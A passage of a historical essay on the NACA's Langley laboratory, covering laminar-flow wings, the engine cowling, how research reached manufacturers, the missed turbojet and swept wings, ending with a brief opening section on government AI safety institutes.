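Theodorsen was right that Langley needed better theory to improve its wing sections further. The staff designed the laminar shapes with his equations, and would have had little chance of finding them by varying camber and thickness. But he was wrong to think that airfoil testing was nearly finished, or that a pressurised tunnel had to be turbulent. Like Munk's, his theory ignored friction, so it could not predict where the boundary layer would become turbulent or how much drag would result. Jacobs was right that only experiments in smooth air could settle those points, and he was the better judge of when an approximate answer was good enough. But he had been wrong earlier to hope that laminar sections would emerge from routine tests.

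### Rivets, dust and the Mustang

The NACA described the new sections in a confidential report in June 1939. In its public annual report for that year, the agency said a new principle had reduced a wing's basic drag by about two-thirds, a larger reduction than the first tunnel comparison had shown. The first aircraft to use a laminar-flow section was the North American P-51 Mustang, a fighter whose prototype Langley helped test from 1940. Its designer, Edgar Schmued, insisted that the finished metal skin match the calculated outline, whereas on other aircraft overlapping sheets added thickness to the planned shape.

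The Mustang was fast and had a long range, but its wing performed worse in service than in the wind tunnel. Unlike Langley's polished models, factory wings had small errors in shape, and ground crews could not keep them perfectly smooth and clean. George Gray, who wrote about the NACA's work for the public, claimed that the flow stayed laminar over about the first half of the chord. Langley engineers said that in operation it stayed laminar only in a very small region near the front edge.

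In the flat-plate example, this is the difference between saving 46 per cent of the friction and perhaps 5 per cent. A speck of dirt also matters more on a low-drag wing than on an ordinary one, because the drag from the turbulence it causes is a larger share of the total. The Mustang's section was still excellent at high speed. Its gentle pressure distribution meant that the air over the wing reached the speed of sound at a higher flight speed than on many older sections, and this advantage did not depend on a perfect surface.

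The smoke-tunnel tests had already shown that roughness could cause turbulence, so the problem should not have surprised anyone. Jacobs's group had learned to control the pressure through the wing's shape, but the smoothness of its surface depended on factories and ground crews. A designer who used the tunnel's drag figure to estimate a new fighter's speed would have overestimated it, even if the wing section was right and the drag measurement was accurate.

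## How did results reach manufacturers, and who chose the research?

Most NACA results reached aircraft firms as free printed reports, but firms often learned the main findings earlier from blueprints, conferences and visits. Firms could also suggest research, though they had no reserved seats on the Main Committee that governed the agency. Work on the engine cowling, for example, began with a request from manufacturers, and the cowling was later fitted to a record-breaking aeroplane.

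### From a request to a flying aeroplane

According to Roland, the NACA authorised the navy's request for cowling research at once, because it always met military requests. Manufacturers had raised the same problem at the NACA's first conference with them in May 1926, but it put them off until the Propeller Research Tunnel was nearly ready. After they asked again in 1927, the NACA approved a research authorisation on 22 June. This was a short form stating the purpose and method of an investigation. Once Langley had a signed copy, the engineer-in-charge could order work and the chief clerk could pay for it.

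Tests began in July. By the end of the year, the NACA was sending manufacturers blueprints of a proposed cowling and asking for comments. In November 1928 it issued a preliminary report and sponsored an article in the magazine *Aviation*, partly to make sure the public gave it credit. Two fuller reports followed in 1929. That February, a Lockheed Air Express with the new cowling crossed the United States in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes, and the company telegraphed that the record would have been "impossible without new cowling". The telegram is a grateful customer's praise rather than a measurement, but the dates show that a firm was flying the cowling about 20 months after the NACA authorised the research.

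The firms that received the blueprints, presumably all American, had nearly a year's lead over anyone who waited for the first published account. Early data on where to place engine nacelles on a wing could be just as valuable, since a designer could use the best position without reading the full report.

Langley reviewed its reports before Washington published them. Three or four colleagues met to criticise a draft's accuracy, soundness and clarity. Their chairman could not formally reject it, but told the author's division chief whether the author had made the changes. Hansen found that, in practice, the reviewers rarely met a second time, and authors could easily ignore comments that arrived weeks later from other laboratories. Such a review could catch one engineer's slip, but was less likely to catch an assumption that most of the staff shared, such as the neglected effect of the support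 struts in the variable-density tunnel.

### Reports for different purposes

The NACA issued results in several forms, with different degrees of polish:

| Form | Contents | Main readers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance data | Plans or figures of immediate interest | Manufacturers | Before the formal report |
| Technical Note | Preliminary results, in typescript | Aeronautical engineers generally | During an investigation |
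| Technical Report | Fully edited results, in print | Congress, universities, firms and the armed services | Usually after a main stage of the work |
| Technical Memorandum | Mostly translations of foreign papers | Aeronautical engineers generally | After translation |
| Advance Confidential Report | Urgent wartime results | People with authorisation | Before any open publication |

The NACA's reputation depended on its Technical Reports. The Government Printing Office bound them into the agency's annual report to Congress, and the NACA also mailed separate copies to a long list of subscribers. A chart the NACA printed to explain its publications (NACA 1954) also includes several series from the war.

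During the war, Langley gave quick, confidential bulletins priority over polished reports. The NACA later reprinted many of them as "Wartime Reports". One of these, *Static-Thrust Investigation* (Lipson, 1946), covers helicopter rotors with blade sections from the NACA's airfoil families. According to a note on its cover, such papers had first gone to "an authorized group requiring them for the war effort", and some had received no technical editing. Firms in the group got results sooner but with less checking, while other firms had to wait until the NACA lifted the restrictions.

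### Choosing figures that designers could use

Fast delivery was of little use if designers could not work with the figures. Fred Weick and Max Munk disagreed over propeller coefficients, with Weick putting ease of use ahead of elegance. The choice of coefficients would not have changed what the laboratory measured, only how much calculation designers had to do. Before joining Langley, Weick had worked for the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics and written a guide to help people make propellers for home-built aircraft.

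A similar choice arises with whole propellers. Engineers commonly describe a propeller's working conditions with two coefficients:

J = V / (nD) and C_P = P / (ρ n³ D⁵)

where V is the flight speed, n the number of turns per second, D the diameter, P the engine's power and ρ the density of the air. These are convenient for recording a test, but both contain the diameter, which is often what the designer wants to find. Dividing J⁵ by C_P removes it. The fifth root of the result is the speed-power coefficient:

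C_S = V (ρ / (P n²))^(1/5)

Suppose a 200-horsepower (149,000-watt) engine turns a propeller 30 times a second at a flight speed of 50 metres per second. At sea level, C_S is 1.23. If a chart shows that the best propeller for this value has a J of 0.65, the diameter is 50 / (30 × 0.65), or 2.6 metres. With a chart of C_P against J, the designer would have had to guess a diameter, check it and try again.

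Sometimes the most usable figures were calculated rather than measured directly. *Navy propeller section characteristics as used in propeller design* gave "artificial" characteristics for a set of blade sections. Its compiler calculated them for one section from tests of complete model propellers, then extended them to other sections at high Reynolds numbers. Designers could use these figures in blade-element theory, which adds up the forces on short slices of a blade. Someone studying the flow round a single section would still have needed direct measurements.

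### Equal access and its price

The NACA's general rule was to release its findings to all companies at the same time. Its officers worried about firms that tried to use Langley as a private consultant. A few weeks after the 1934 conference, a representative of the manufacturer Chance Vought arrived on a Saturday morning, questioned the chief of aerodynamics for an hour and bothered one of the staff at home that afternoon. On Monday the visitor occupied Weick and another leading engineer for six and a half hours. The chief concluded that the company mainly wanted extra data for an aircraft it was designing.

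By 1938, guides at the laboratory could not give visitors unpublished results without a letter from Washington. Staff could not discuss research problems without permission from the engineer-in-charge or a division chief. One industry representative later complained that a company could not even watch the tests of its own equipment. These rules made favouritism harder, but they also stopped engineers from asking the informal questions that might have shown them how far to trust a curve. The NACA relaxed the rules during the war, when speed mattered more than fairness between competitors.

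Firms could also pay for private tests. In the 1920s the NACA generally refused such work because it took time from general research and its results were public property. It told firms to use private or university tunnels, but this advice became less helpful once the NACA had tunnels that nobody else could match. Under a policy of 1931, amended in 1936, an American firm could order a test that only the NACA was equipped to do. The firm supplied the model and paid twice the estimated cost. The NACA sent it the results but kept the right to use them for the government and to publish them if it thought this was in the national interest.

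The high fee discouraged firms from using Langley for routine development, and the right to publish protected the public's claim on the results. But a small company would have found the fee harder to pay, and might have had more to lose if a rival learned of its one good idea. Roland concludes that the policy favoured large manufacturers. More than one member of Langley's staff thought Martin and Boeing were abusing their access.

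### No seats for industry

In its first year the NACA decided to give industry no direct representation on the Main Committee and only a limited number of places on the subcommittees. It wanted to avoid any suspicion that it belonged to an aviation trust, a group of companies controlling the market. The policy followed an argument that Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, had made in 1915. Roosevelt argued that the government's representatives should always have control because government departments would carry out the work and answer for the money, while private members would have "more or less commercial" interests.

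This was a good argument for a government majority, but it did not require keeping manufacturers off the committee altogether. Britain's research committee gave the manufacturers' trade body a seat for several years in the 1920s. American manufacturers challenged their exclusion most strongly early in that decade, when they were short of orders and hoping for federal aid. They were also angry that the NACA would not support a separate air service. The NACA responded by agreeing in principle that industry should often have members on temporary subcommittees for specific problems.

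In 1927 Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of the navy and former chief physicist at Langley, proposed adding three or four industry members to each of the main technical committees for aerodynamics and engines. He had concluded from five years on the materials committee, which included people from industry, that their presence did no harm. George Lewis, the NACA's director of research, objected that the committees would become unwieldy and that nobody could devise a fair way to balance the different companies. Lewis won, and engine makers still had no seat on the committee that oversaw engine research.

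Lewis's point about fairness was the stronger of the two, because a firm with a seat could have learned of promising work before its rivals. The materials committee was evidence that this problem could be managed, although the NACA had little choice there because most experts on aircraft metals worked in industry. The question came up again in 1931, when Joseph Ames, the NACA's chairman, suggested choosing one of three industry men for a vacancy on the Main Committee. The seat went to Charles Lindbergh, who had no public ties to a manufacturer.

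### The annual conferences

Manufacturers' main formal opportunity to influence the programme was an annual conference at Langley. The NACA sent 38 invitations to the first, on 24 May 1926. Guests toured the laboratory, heard about current work and proposed new research. By 1936 the conference took two days, one for industry executives, engineers and officials and the other for government users of aircraft, engineering societies and professional schools. More than 300 people attended each day. Many travelled down Chesapeake Bay on an overnight steamer, where John Victory, the NACA's secretary, assigned the cabins to encourage useful conversations.

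Guests made 72 suggestions at the 1935 conference alone. Langley commented on each one in writing, and Washington sent its recommendations to the relevant subcommittees. Yet Hansen counts only 15 new research authorisations from all the conferences between 1926 and 1939. That number makes industry's influence look smaller than it was, because many suggestions fell under authorisations that already existed. Hansen lists ten proposals from Douglas Aircraft in 1935 with the NACA's replies:

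| NACA's reply | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New research authorisation | 1 | Handling an aircraft after one engine fails |
| Existing research covered it | 7 | Landing in a short distance; ice on carburettors and ailerons; landing in a crosswind |
| Outside the NACA's functions | 2 | Fast-acting retractable landing gear; the effect of airport contours on taxiing aircraft |

These ten are a selection, so the proportions may not be typical. But they show that a suggestion could affect research without producing a new authorisation. The reply on crosswind landings, for example, included an admission that the problem should get more attention in the existing programme.

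The conferences gradually became more of a display. In 1931 Lewis told Langley that suggestions were taking up too much time, asked for them in writing where possible and ordered the staff to shorten the discussion. In 1937 the chief of aerodynamics proposed stopping the wind tunnels earlier so that engineers could rehearse. Two years later Eastman Jacobs, who headed the variable-density tunnel section, wrote that "a pretense should at least be made" of inviting ideas. But written suggestions let a manufacturer describe a problem without revealing it to competitors in the audience. Many firms wrote to the NACA after the conferences or sent someone to discuss an idea.

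Roland points out that the conferences favoured companies that could afford to send people, since guests could learn results months before publication. The conferences were also good publicity, because they showed congressmen who didn't read technical reports what the government's money had bought. In 1939 the NACA renamed the event an "inspection". With war approaching, it restricted attendance to military representatives and a few contractors they had chosen. Conferences for industry resumed in 1946.

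### Military requests and engineers' initiative

The armed services could get research approved much more easily than manufacturers could. Their requests went directly to the NACA's Executive Committee, which approved them unless they duplicated other work. Suggestions from manufacturers first went to a technical subcommittee. After 1926 Lewis also required Langley's engineers to send proposals through him, so that they could not win over a subcommittee on their own. In 1922 Ames had criticised Britain's National Physical Laboratory because its researchers needed a committee's approval for every investigation, but Lewis's formal rules were much the same.

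In practice, Langley's staff had more freedom. The Washington office rarely turned down an idea that had survived discussion at the laboratory. Many authorisations had vague titles such as "tests on wings" and stayed open for years, and Lewis and Henry Reid, the engineer-in-charge, tolerated some work that had no authorisation. Engineers also learned to use the priority given to military work. At a meeting on aircraft stability in 1936, Weick advised getting army and navy approval for Langley's own programme so that urgent military tests would not displace it.

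An investigation could move far from its original purpose, as one army request shows. In February 1923 the army asked for a comparison of six sets of wings on the Sperry Messenger, a small biplane. Washington asked Langley how and when it could do the work, but did not ask whether the work was worth doing. The NACA signed the authorisation in July and received $3,000 from the army, but the head of Langley's wind tunnels estimated that the tests would cost at least $9,500 more. When the aircraft arrived, the staff discovered that nobody had fitted three of the six sets to it before.

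The army's plan also relied on methods from an earlier army report that Langley considered full of errors. Lewis feared that open criticism would antagonise a client, so he told the staff to use their own methods and leave the report out of their bibliography. This avoided a dispute, but other engineers who had the army's report got no warning that Langley distrusted it.

Langley tested four sets of wings before it judged the Messenger structurally unsafe. The final report, in July 1928, concluded that changing from one reasonably good wing section to another had little effect on an aircraft's performance, apart from its maximum lift. The staff had also used the same authorisation to measure the drag of the Messenger's fuselage and exposed parts in the Propeller Research Tunnel. They estimated that the fixed landing gear caused nearly 40 per cent of the aeroplane's drag. For a designer seeking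 more speed, this estimate was probably more useful than the wing comparison the army had ordered.

### Translations and changes of job

The NACA collected foreign research as well as producing its own. In June 1919 it opened an office in Paris to obtain, exchange, translate and summarise reports from Europe, which the NACA's publications committee distributed in the United States. The airfoil digest of 1920 was an early product. The NACA could publish translations quickly, and its English version of Wladimir Margoulis's proposal for a carbon-dioxide wind tunnel appeared only five months after the French original. Translation gave American designers access to work they might otherwise have missed, but it did not make the measurements more reliable, as the odd curves in the digest showed.

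Engineers also carried knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Weick came to Langley from a navy bureau, and Walter Diehl, of the same bureau, visited often and advised Lewis on technical disputes. From the late 1920s, growing aircraft companies hired many of the young engineers whom the NACA wanted. Ames told Congress in 1927 that graduates could start work in industry immediately, but had to take a civil service examination and wait a long time to join the NACA. Some still chose Langley, including an MIT graduate who turned down better-paid offers in 1929 because he regarded the laboratory as the best postgraduate course in the world. When engineers trained there later left for industry, their new employers gained people who knew how to read Langley's reports.

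Warner's career shows how much influence a person could have without an official industry seat. After leaving the navy, he became editor of *Aviation* and a member of the NACA, and by 1935 he was also a consultant to Douglas. He asked the NACA to help specify the stability and control that a new Douglas airliner should have. The NACA's aerodynamics committee, which Warner chaired, approved a study that December. Langley's engineers measured how aircraft responded to their controls and compared the results with pilots' opinions. By 1941 they had numerical requirements for good handling, which the army and navy adapted the following year. The study helped makers of many kinds of aircraft, but a company without a consultant like Warner would have found it harder to get its question studied.

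## How much did the laboratories contribute, and what did they miss?

By 1942 the army and navy had adapted Langley's figures for good handling, which is clear evidence that people used its research. Showing that this made aircraft better takes more evidence, and showing that manufacturers would not have found the same things themselves takes even more.

Use is the easiest of these to document. Hansen counts 137 types of aircraft that Langley tested between 1941 and 1945. They made up more than half of the types the army and navy ordered, and included virtually every one that saw combat. Jaiwon Shin, while head of aeronautics research at NASA, claimed that every production aeroplane flying relied on some technology derived from the NACA's work. Shin was speaking for the NACA's successor, and an aeroplane would need only one feature derived from a Langley report to fit the claim.

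Showing that a feature improves an aircraft requires comparing the aircraft with and without it. The Lockheed Air Express reached 157 miles an hour without an NACA cowling and 177 with one, which at equal power implies a drag coefficient about 30 per cent lower. But Hansen points out that engineers had to fit each cowling to its aeroplane, and that a Bellanca or a Stinson would have gained much less than the aircraft in the famous trials, so the best-known measurements come from favourable cases.

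### The $25 cowling

In November 1928 the NACA's Washington office told the press that manufacturers could install its cowling for about $25 an aeroplane. It estimated that the industry could save more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given the agency in total up to then. The NACA's budget was $470,000 in 1925 and $1.3 million in 1930, of which $525,000 was for building the Full-Scale Tunnel.

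A saving of that size depends on how many aircraft carry the cowling, how much they fly and what the flying costs. Suppose that operators use the extra speed to fly the same routes in less time. The yearly saving is then

S = N H c (1 − V₁/V₂)

where N is the number of aircraft, H the hours each flew in a year before the change, c the cost of an hour's flying, and V₁ and V₂ the speeds before and after. The figures below assume 500 hours a year at $50 an hour. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not the NACA's own.

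| Case | Yearly saving per aircraft | Aircraft needed to save $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every aircraft gains as much speed as the Air Express | $2,825 | 1,770 |
| Every aircraft gains 5 per cent | $1,190 | 4,200 |
| Every aircraft gains as much as the Air Express, but another cowling would have saved half as much | $1,412 | 3,540 |

So the $5 million figure was possible, but only with a large fleet and a good result on nearly every aircraft. The formula also treats all costs as hourly, although an owner pays for insurance and hangar space whether the aeroplane flies or not. $25 might have bought the metal for a cowling, but it is unlikely to have covered the engineering needed to make each installation cool properly.

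The third row matters most for judging the NACA's contribution. Britain's Townend ring was already reducing the drag of radial engines, and some Lockheed engineers reportedly claimed that the NACA based its design on the cowling of their 1927 Vega. Roland doubts this because Lockheed's telegram gave the NACA all the credit. Even so, the NACA should be credited only with the difference between its cowling and whatever firms would otherwise have used, and the announced figure covers the cowling's whole effect.

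The NACA made a bolder estimate in 1933, when it was defending its budget. Langley's staff calculated that six recent pieces of research were together saving more money each year than the agency had received in its 18 years. Joseph Ames, the chairman, told a senator that every dollar spent on NACA research saved ten dollars a year in aviation costs. John Victory, the NACA's secretary, used to describe a statistician as someone who draws a precise line "from an unwarranted assumption to a foregone conclusion", and Roland thinks the description fits these estimates. He still accepts that the government got a sizable return, especially in the early years, when aeroplanes had much room for improvement.

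Victory also collected praise, copying compliments from incoming letters onto cards, often out of context, until the file was more than two feet thick. Some came from guests thanking the NACA for a conference, some from firms that depended on the agency, and a few from letters Victory had drafted for other people to sign. Roland believes most of the correspondents were sincere, but the file is poor evidence of the research's value because Victory chose what went into it.

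### Would firms have done the work themselves?

Economic historians credit government research with a large role in the development of aircraft. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, describes the modern airliner as the product of more than a century of small improvements. A great many of these improvements came from programmes that the armed services or government laboratories sponsored. A history published by NASA (2015) calls the positive economic effects of aeronautical research "generally accepted".

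However, the federal government did much more than pay for research. Mowery, in *Federal Funding of Research and Development in Transportation*, argues that policy affected both the supply of new ideas and the demand for aircraft that used them. The value of American aircraft production rose fivefold between 1926 and 1929, but wind tunnels alone cannot explain the rise, because those years also brought airmail contracts, steady military orders and the excitement over Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris. *The U.S. commercial aircraft industry* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 2010) uses the industry to study how American research moved from largely private funding to a larger federal share after the Second World War. The government's growing part in the industry makes it even harder to estimate what private firms would have done alone.

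Walter Vincenti's book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) describes how one manufacturer bypassed the NACA's catalogue. In 1937 David Davis, a private inventor, offered the Consolidated Aircraft company a wing section drawn from his own formulas. Consolidated paid for a test at the California Institute of Technology. The model had remarkably little drag, and its lift rose with angle almost as fast as frictionless theory allows. Langley's 78 related sections had reached only 81 to 95 per cent of the theoretical rate. The tunnel's staff suspected an error and repeated the test, but the result held, and few people could explain it. Consolidated used the section on a flying boat and then on the B-24 Liberator bomber, of which American factories built more than 18,000.

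The likely explanation, which came later, is that Davis had happened on a shape that kept the boundary layer laminar over much of a smooth model. Eastman Jacobs's group at Langley was trying to design such a shape. Factory-built wings with rivets and dirt on them probably lost most of the benefit, as the Mustang's did.

The B-24 also had an unusually long, narrow wing, with an aspect ratio of about 11.5, compared with about 7.6 for the B-17. By Prandtl's formula, this made its induced drag coefficient about a third lower than the B-17's at the same lift coefficient. Much of the wing's efficiency may therefore have come from applying a rule that any designer could have looked up since the early 1920s.

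The case is good evidence that a firm could find a successful section without a government laboratory, as long as it could use a university's wind tunnel. But Consolidated got only one shape and one set of curves. Its engineers had no explanation for the low drag, so they could not tell whether a production aircraft would have it too, or how to alter the section for a different aircraft. Firms had less reason to pay for that kind of explanation, because their competitors could use it too.

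### Tichenor's attack and Hoover's order

In a December 1930 editorial called "Why the NACA?", Frank Tichenor, editor of *Aero Digest*, argued that the NACA had the best equipment in the world but had produced hardly any research of scientific value. He considered the wing sections its one real contribution from experiment and said it had not followed them up. He described the cowling as a development of an existing idea, inferior to the Townend ring, and dismissed the rest of the work as measurement without a purpose, "at best a kind of indoor golf".

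In March 1932 Tichenor divided the NACA's spending for 1931, about $1.4 million, by its 13 technical papers and got a cost of more than $100,000 per paper. The arithmetic is correct, but the spending included new tunnels that would serve for decades, and the count left out the preliminary notes and advance data that manufacturers often found most useful. Hansen calls the calculation absurd. It has the same weakness as the NACA's claims for the cowling, since both reduce very different pieces of work to a single sum of money.

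The complaint about science was harder to answer. The NACA had told Congress for years that it did fundamental scientific research. Elton Miller, Langley's chief of aerodynamics, conceded in an internal reply that very little of the work was fundamental in the usual sense, but argued that research "need not necessarily be aimless to be scientific". Edward Warner replied publicly in *Aviation* that scientific research belonged in the universities. Tichenor took this as an admission and asked whether the NACA had one policy for obtaining money and another for spending it.

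NACA staff suspected that Max Munk, by then a consulting editor at *Aero Digest*, was supplying the arguments, and Roland thinks they were probably right. Some of the demands were fanciful, such as Tichenor's call for research that might multiply a wing's lift by ten or cut its drag to a tenth. But the general complaint that the NACA explored too little was fair. Tichenor included "jet action" among the subjects that a national laboratory ought to explore, though he listed it beside vibrating surfaces and lubrication and was hardly predicting the jet engine.

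The NACA survived proposals to abolish it from Senator William Borah in 1920 and from General Billy Mitchell, who saw the agency as an obstacle to a separate air force, in 1925. The Depression made the threat more serious. In June 1932 a senator called for Congress to abolish the NACA or at least halve its funding, and on 9 December President Hoover signed an order to end its independence. Hansen describes the order as abolition, but in Roland's account Hoover meant to transfer the NACA to the Department of Commerce, so the laboratory would presumably have continued under new management.

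The agency's defenders included Orville Wright, Lindbergh and the secretary of the navy, who warned that the navy would have to do the research itself. The House of Representatives rejected Hoover's whole reorganisation in January 1933, mainly because Democrats wanted to leave the matter to Franklin Roosevelt, so the vote doesn't show what members thought of the NACA's research. The agency's general budget fell by a third between 1932 and 1934, and Congress gave it no construction money from 1931 until 1937, although public works funds paid for some building. In 1937 the Brookings Institution again recommended abolishing the agency, and it too objected to the agency's unusual structure rather than its results.

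### Roland and Hansen

The two main historians of the NACA disagree about what these attacks revealed. Roland considers the agency arguably the most productive aeronautical research establishment in the world for most of its life, but he argues in *Model Research* that success brought on "tunnel vision" and that Langley's engineers "promptly lost sight of events outside those narrow chambers". They did excellent work in aerodynamics but gave other fields too little attention. The NACA also chose projects through committees, which were easy to defend in Washington but unlikely to back a strange idea.

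Roland's best evidence is a passage from the NACA's annual report for 1930, which described the main theoretical foundations of aerodynamics as firmly laid, with "no new outstanding general problems" in sight. Researchers who believe the theory is complete have little reason to look for anything that contradicts it. Roland also argues that the constant need to defend the budget damaged the agency's judgement. Its leaders said so often that they were doing fundamental research that they came to believe it, and so could not see clearly what they were neglecting.

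Hansen thinks Tichenor judged the NACA by the wrong standard. Congress had asked for practical solutions, and the aircraft of the 1930s improved through what historians call engineering science, which combines physical insight, planned experiments and applied mathematics and differs from both pure science and mere tinkering. Hansen's main example is the cowling programme. On this view, the NACA was right to let engineers run the laboratory but wrong to describe their work to the public as science, which invited people like Tichenor to judge it that way.

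Hansen is more convincing about the years when designers agreed on the basic design of an aeroplane. A metal monoplane with piston engines had dozens of parts to improve, and Langley's methods suited that work well. But a laboratory can solve every problem its customers bring and still miss a change that makes many of those problems irrelevant. Roland's criticism applies to that kind of failure, and the jet engine is the best test of his criticism.

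### How the NACA missed the turbojet

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed and pushes the aircraft forwards. In 1923 the NACA published a study in which Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, saw "no prospect whatsoever" that jet propulsion would be practical. Buckingham calculated that at 250 miles an hour a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller giving the same thrust. He also assumed the machinery would be as heavy as an industrial turbine.

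Speed was crucial to this result. A jet wastes the energy that it leaves behind in moving air, and the share of its power that does useful work is at best roughly

η = 2 / (1 + v/V)

where v is the speed of the jet and V that of the aircraft. Early turbojets expelled gas at about 2,000 feet, or 610 metres, a second. At 250 miles an hour η is 0.31, but at 500 it is 0.54. Propellers, meanwhile, get worse at high speed, as the air round their tips approaches the speed of sound. Hansen finds no fault with Buckingham's analysis, only with the assumptions. The answer was reasonable for the aircraft of 1923 and became less so as aircraft got faster.

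Langley had an early chance to reconsider in the late 1920s, when a naval supply officer, Sidney Vaughn, proposed a gas-turbine jet engine. Two of Langley's engine specialists rejected it as too heavy and inefficient. Jacobs, who worked on wings, recommended some simple tests in March 1928, but Henry Reid, the engineer-in-charge, sided with the specialists. Reid allowed a "possible exception" for very fast military aeroplanes, where the jet eventually succeeded.

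Jacobs had the calculation redone in January 1939 for speeds of around 500 miles an hour. The result was encouraging, and in 1940 Langley began building a test rig for a ducted fan, in which an ordinary piston engine drove a fan inside a duct and fuel burned in the air behind it. Jacobs had considered a turbine but judged that it would be too heavy and too difficult to make. The rig, nicknamed the Jeep, burned three gallons of petrol a second and frightened visitors. It was built mostly of cheap sheet iron around a borrowed engine.

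Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, ran a turbojet on a test bench in Britain in 1937. In Germany, Hans von Ohain designed a turbojet for the Heinkel company, and it powered the first flight of a jet aircraft on 27 August 1939. Britain's Gloster E.28/39 flew with a Whittle engine in May 1941. The US Army obtained the British design that year, gave it to General Electric to copy and ordered a jet aircraft from Bell, without telling Langley. Bell's XP-59A flew on 1 October 1942. About two weeks later, Jacobs demonstrated the Jeep to the NACA's special committee on jet propulsion, and it failed to burn steadily. The army and navy ended the project in March 1943, citing the Jeep's weight and fuel consumption compared with those of more developed engines.

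Some of the work on jets was useful. In 1938 Jacobs and Eugene Wasielewski designed an axial compressor, which squeezes air through alternating rows of moving and fixed blades. When its blades broke in a test, Jacobs wrongly blamed a basic structural weakness and gave up. Others at Langley continued the work, and Hansen thinks their reports on the compressor's efficiency helped persuade American firms to choose axial compressors for later jet engines.

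### Competing explanations

One explanation is the division of work between agencies. Langley had only a small engine division, and the Bureau of Standards proposed and carried out all three jet studies that the NACA authorised in the early 1930s, which confirmed Buckingham's pessimism. This helps explain why nobody at Langley felt responsible for the subject. But Langley's own specialists had reached the same verdict on Vaughn's engine, so combining the two organisations might only have brought the sceptics together.

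The NACA's exclusion of industry from its main committees probably does not explain why it was late to jet engines. Outsiders might have challenged the specialists, but the engine makers who wanted seats in the 1920s built piston engines and would probably have asked for better piston engines. When the NACA's special committee recommended jet engine contracts in 1941, it chose Allis-Chalmers, Westinghouse and General Electric, which knew about turbines from other industries. Admitting the usual aircraft firms would not have brought in that experience.

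The NACA's habit of improving existing designs explains more of its delay in working on jets. Manufacturers, airlines and the armed services brought it problems with aircraft they already had or were about to buy. In the early 1930s airlines wanted reliable flight at 100 to 200 miles an hour, so an engine suited to 500 did not meet an immediate need. Spencer (2024) notes in *A wartime necessity* that many air forces even entered the Second World War with biplanes not much different from those of the First. Defense Media Network describes the delay as partly deliberate, because the NACA decided early in the war that jets were promising but too immature to be the best use of its resources. That was a reasonable argument in 1940 or 1941, but it cannot explain the lack of work in the decade before.

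Secrecy explains why Langley's engineers spent two years on the wrong engine, but not why they started late. General Henry Arnold, the head of the army's air forces, learned about Whittle's engine in April 1941 and promised the British he would keep it secret. Roland suggests that Arnold had also lost faith in the NACA, while Hansen thinks he mainly feared leaks. William Durand, who chaired the special committee, watched the XP-59A fly but could not tell Langley's engineers about it. In Britain a collaboration committee pooled turbine research among government agencies, whereas two teams at General Electric worked on separate jet projects without knowing about each other.

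The most important failure seems to have been that nobody repeated Buckingham's calculation between 1928 and 1939, as aircraft speeds rose well beyond the speed he had assumed. Langley could have done so without a secret report from Britain, because the NACA itself had published the paper containing his assumption. Jacobs's colleague Albert Sherman reworked the problem in little more than a year once someone asked.

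Foreign government laboratories were not as far ahead of the NACA as the dates suggest. Whittle developed his engine through a small private company, and von Ohain worked for an aircraft manufacturer. Alan Griffith, at Farnborough, had published a theory of turbine blades as small aerofoils in 1926, but he was discouraging when he assessed Whittle's proposal. Göttingen and Farnborough did contribute axial compressors, whose design was close to what they already knew about wings. Hansen observes that aerodynamicists, rather than engine specialists, did much to bring about the turbojet. Reid's choice of advisers in 1928 therefore looks especially unlucky.

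### Swept wings

Jet engines soon made aircraft fast enough to need a different wing. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form over a wing and its drag rises steeply. Angling the wing backwards delays this, because the pressures over it depend mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses its front edge at a right angle. If the angle of sweep is Λ, that part is

V cos Λ

On a wing swept 35 degrees, the component of airspeed perpendicular to the leading edge is 82 per cent of the flight speed. In the ideal case, a wing section whose drag starts to climb at 0.75 of the speed of sound could reach about 0.92 before that happens. Real wings gain less because the air does not follow this simple pattern near the fuselage and the tips.

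Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist who had worked at Göttingen, presented the idea of swept wings at a conference in Rome in 1935. Eastman Jacobs of the NACA was in the audience, but Busemann was discussing supersonic flight, and the fastest aircraft of the day flew at little more than half the speed of sound. Göttingen tested swept wings at speeds just below that of sound from 1939, under Albert Betz, and the idea spread to German aircraft projects during the war. Göttingen was well ahead of most manufacturers in this work, which shows that public laboratories could do more than routine improvement. It had generous funding and a ministry that wanted very fast aircraft.

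At Langley, Robert Jones worked out the advantage of sweep independently in early 1945, starting from Munk's theory. Within months, Allied investigators in Germany found wind tunnel data that supported his conclusion. Boeing redesigned its B-47 bomber with swept wings, and North American did the same with the F-86 fighter.

Britain had a lead in jet engines but put them in aircraft with straight wings, the Gloster Meteor and the de Havilland Vampire. Jacobs noticed the problem when he visited in 1943, and reported that both the British and the US armed services were fitting a new kind of engine to more or less conventional aeroplanes, when the engine needed a new kind of aeroplane as well.

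In 1946 a Senate committee under James Mead criticized the NACA for lacking "vision and imagination" about jets and missiles. The next year General Curtis LeMay wrote that the Germans had been at least five years ahead. Corneliussen explains that LeMay was arguing for expensive new wind tunnels, which the army's air forces and the NACA were competing to control. His estimate was therefore part of a bid for money, much like the NACA's $5 million figure for the cowling.

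## What do government AI institutes produce that developers can use?

Governments began to set up laboratories for advanced AI in 2023. Their staff test the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and study ways of making them safer. Much of this work ends in a private report to one company. The institutes also publish software, test results and a few experiments. The experiments, in which researchers change one part of a model's training and measure the effect, come closest to research that designers could use.

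### The British institute

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that British officials could test their new models before release. The officials' task force became the AI Safety Institute that November. Its £100 million of public money was about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body inside the science ministry and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

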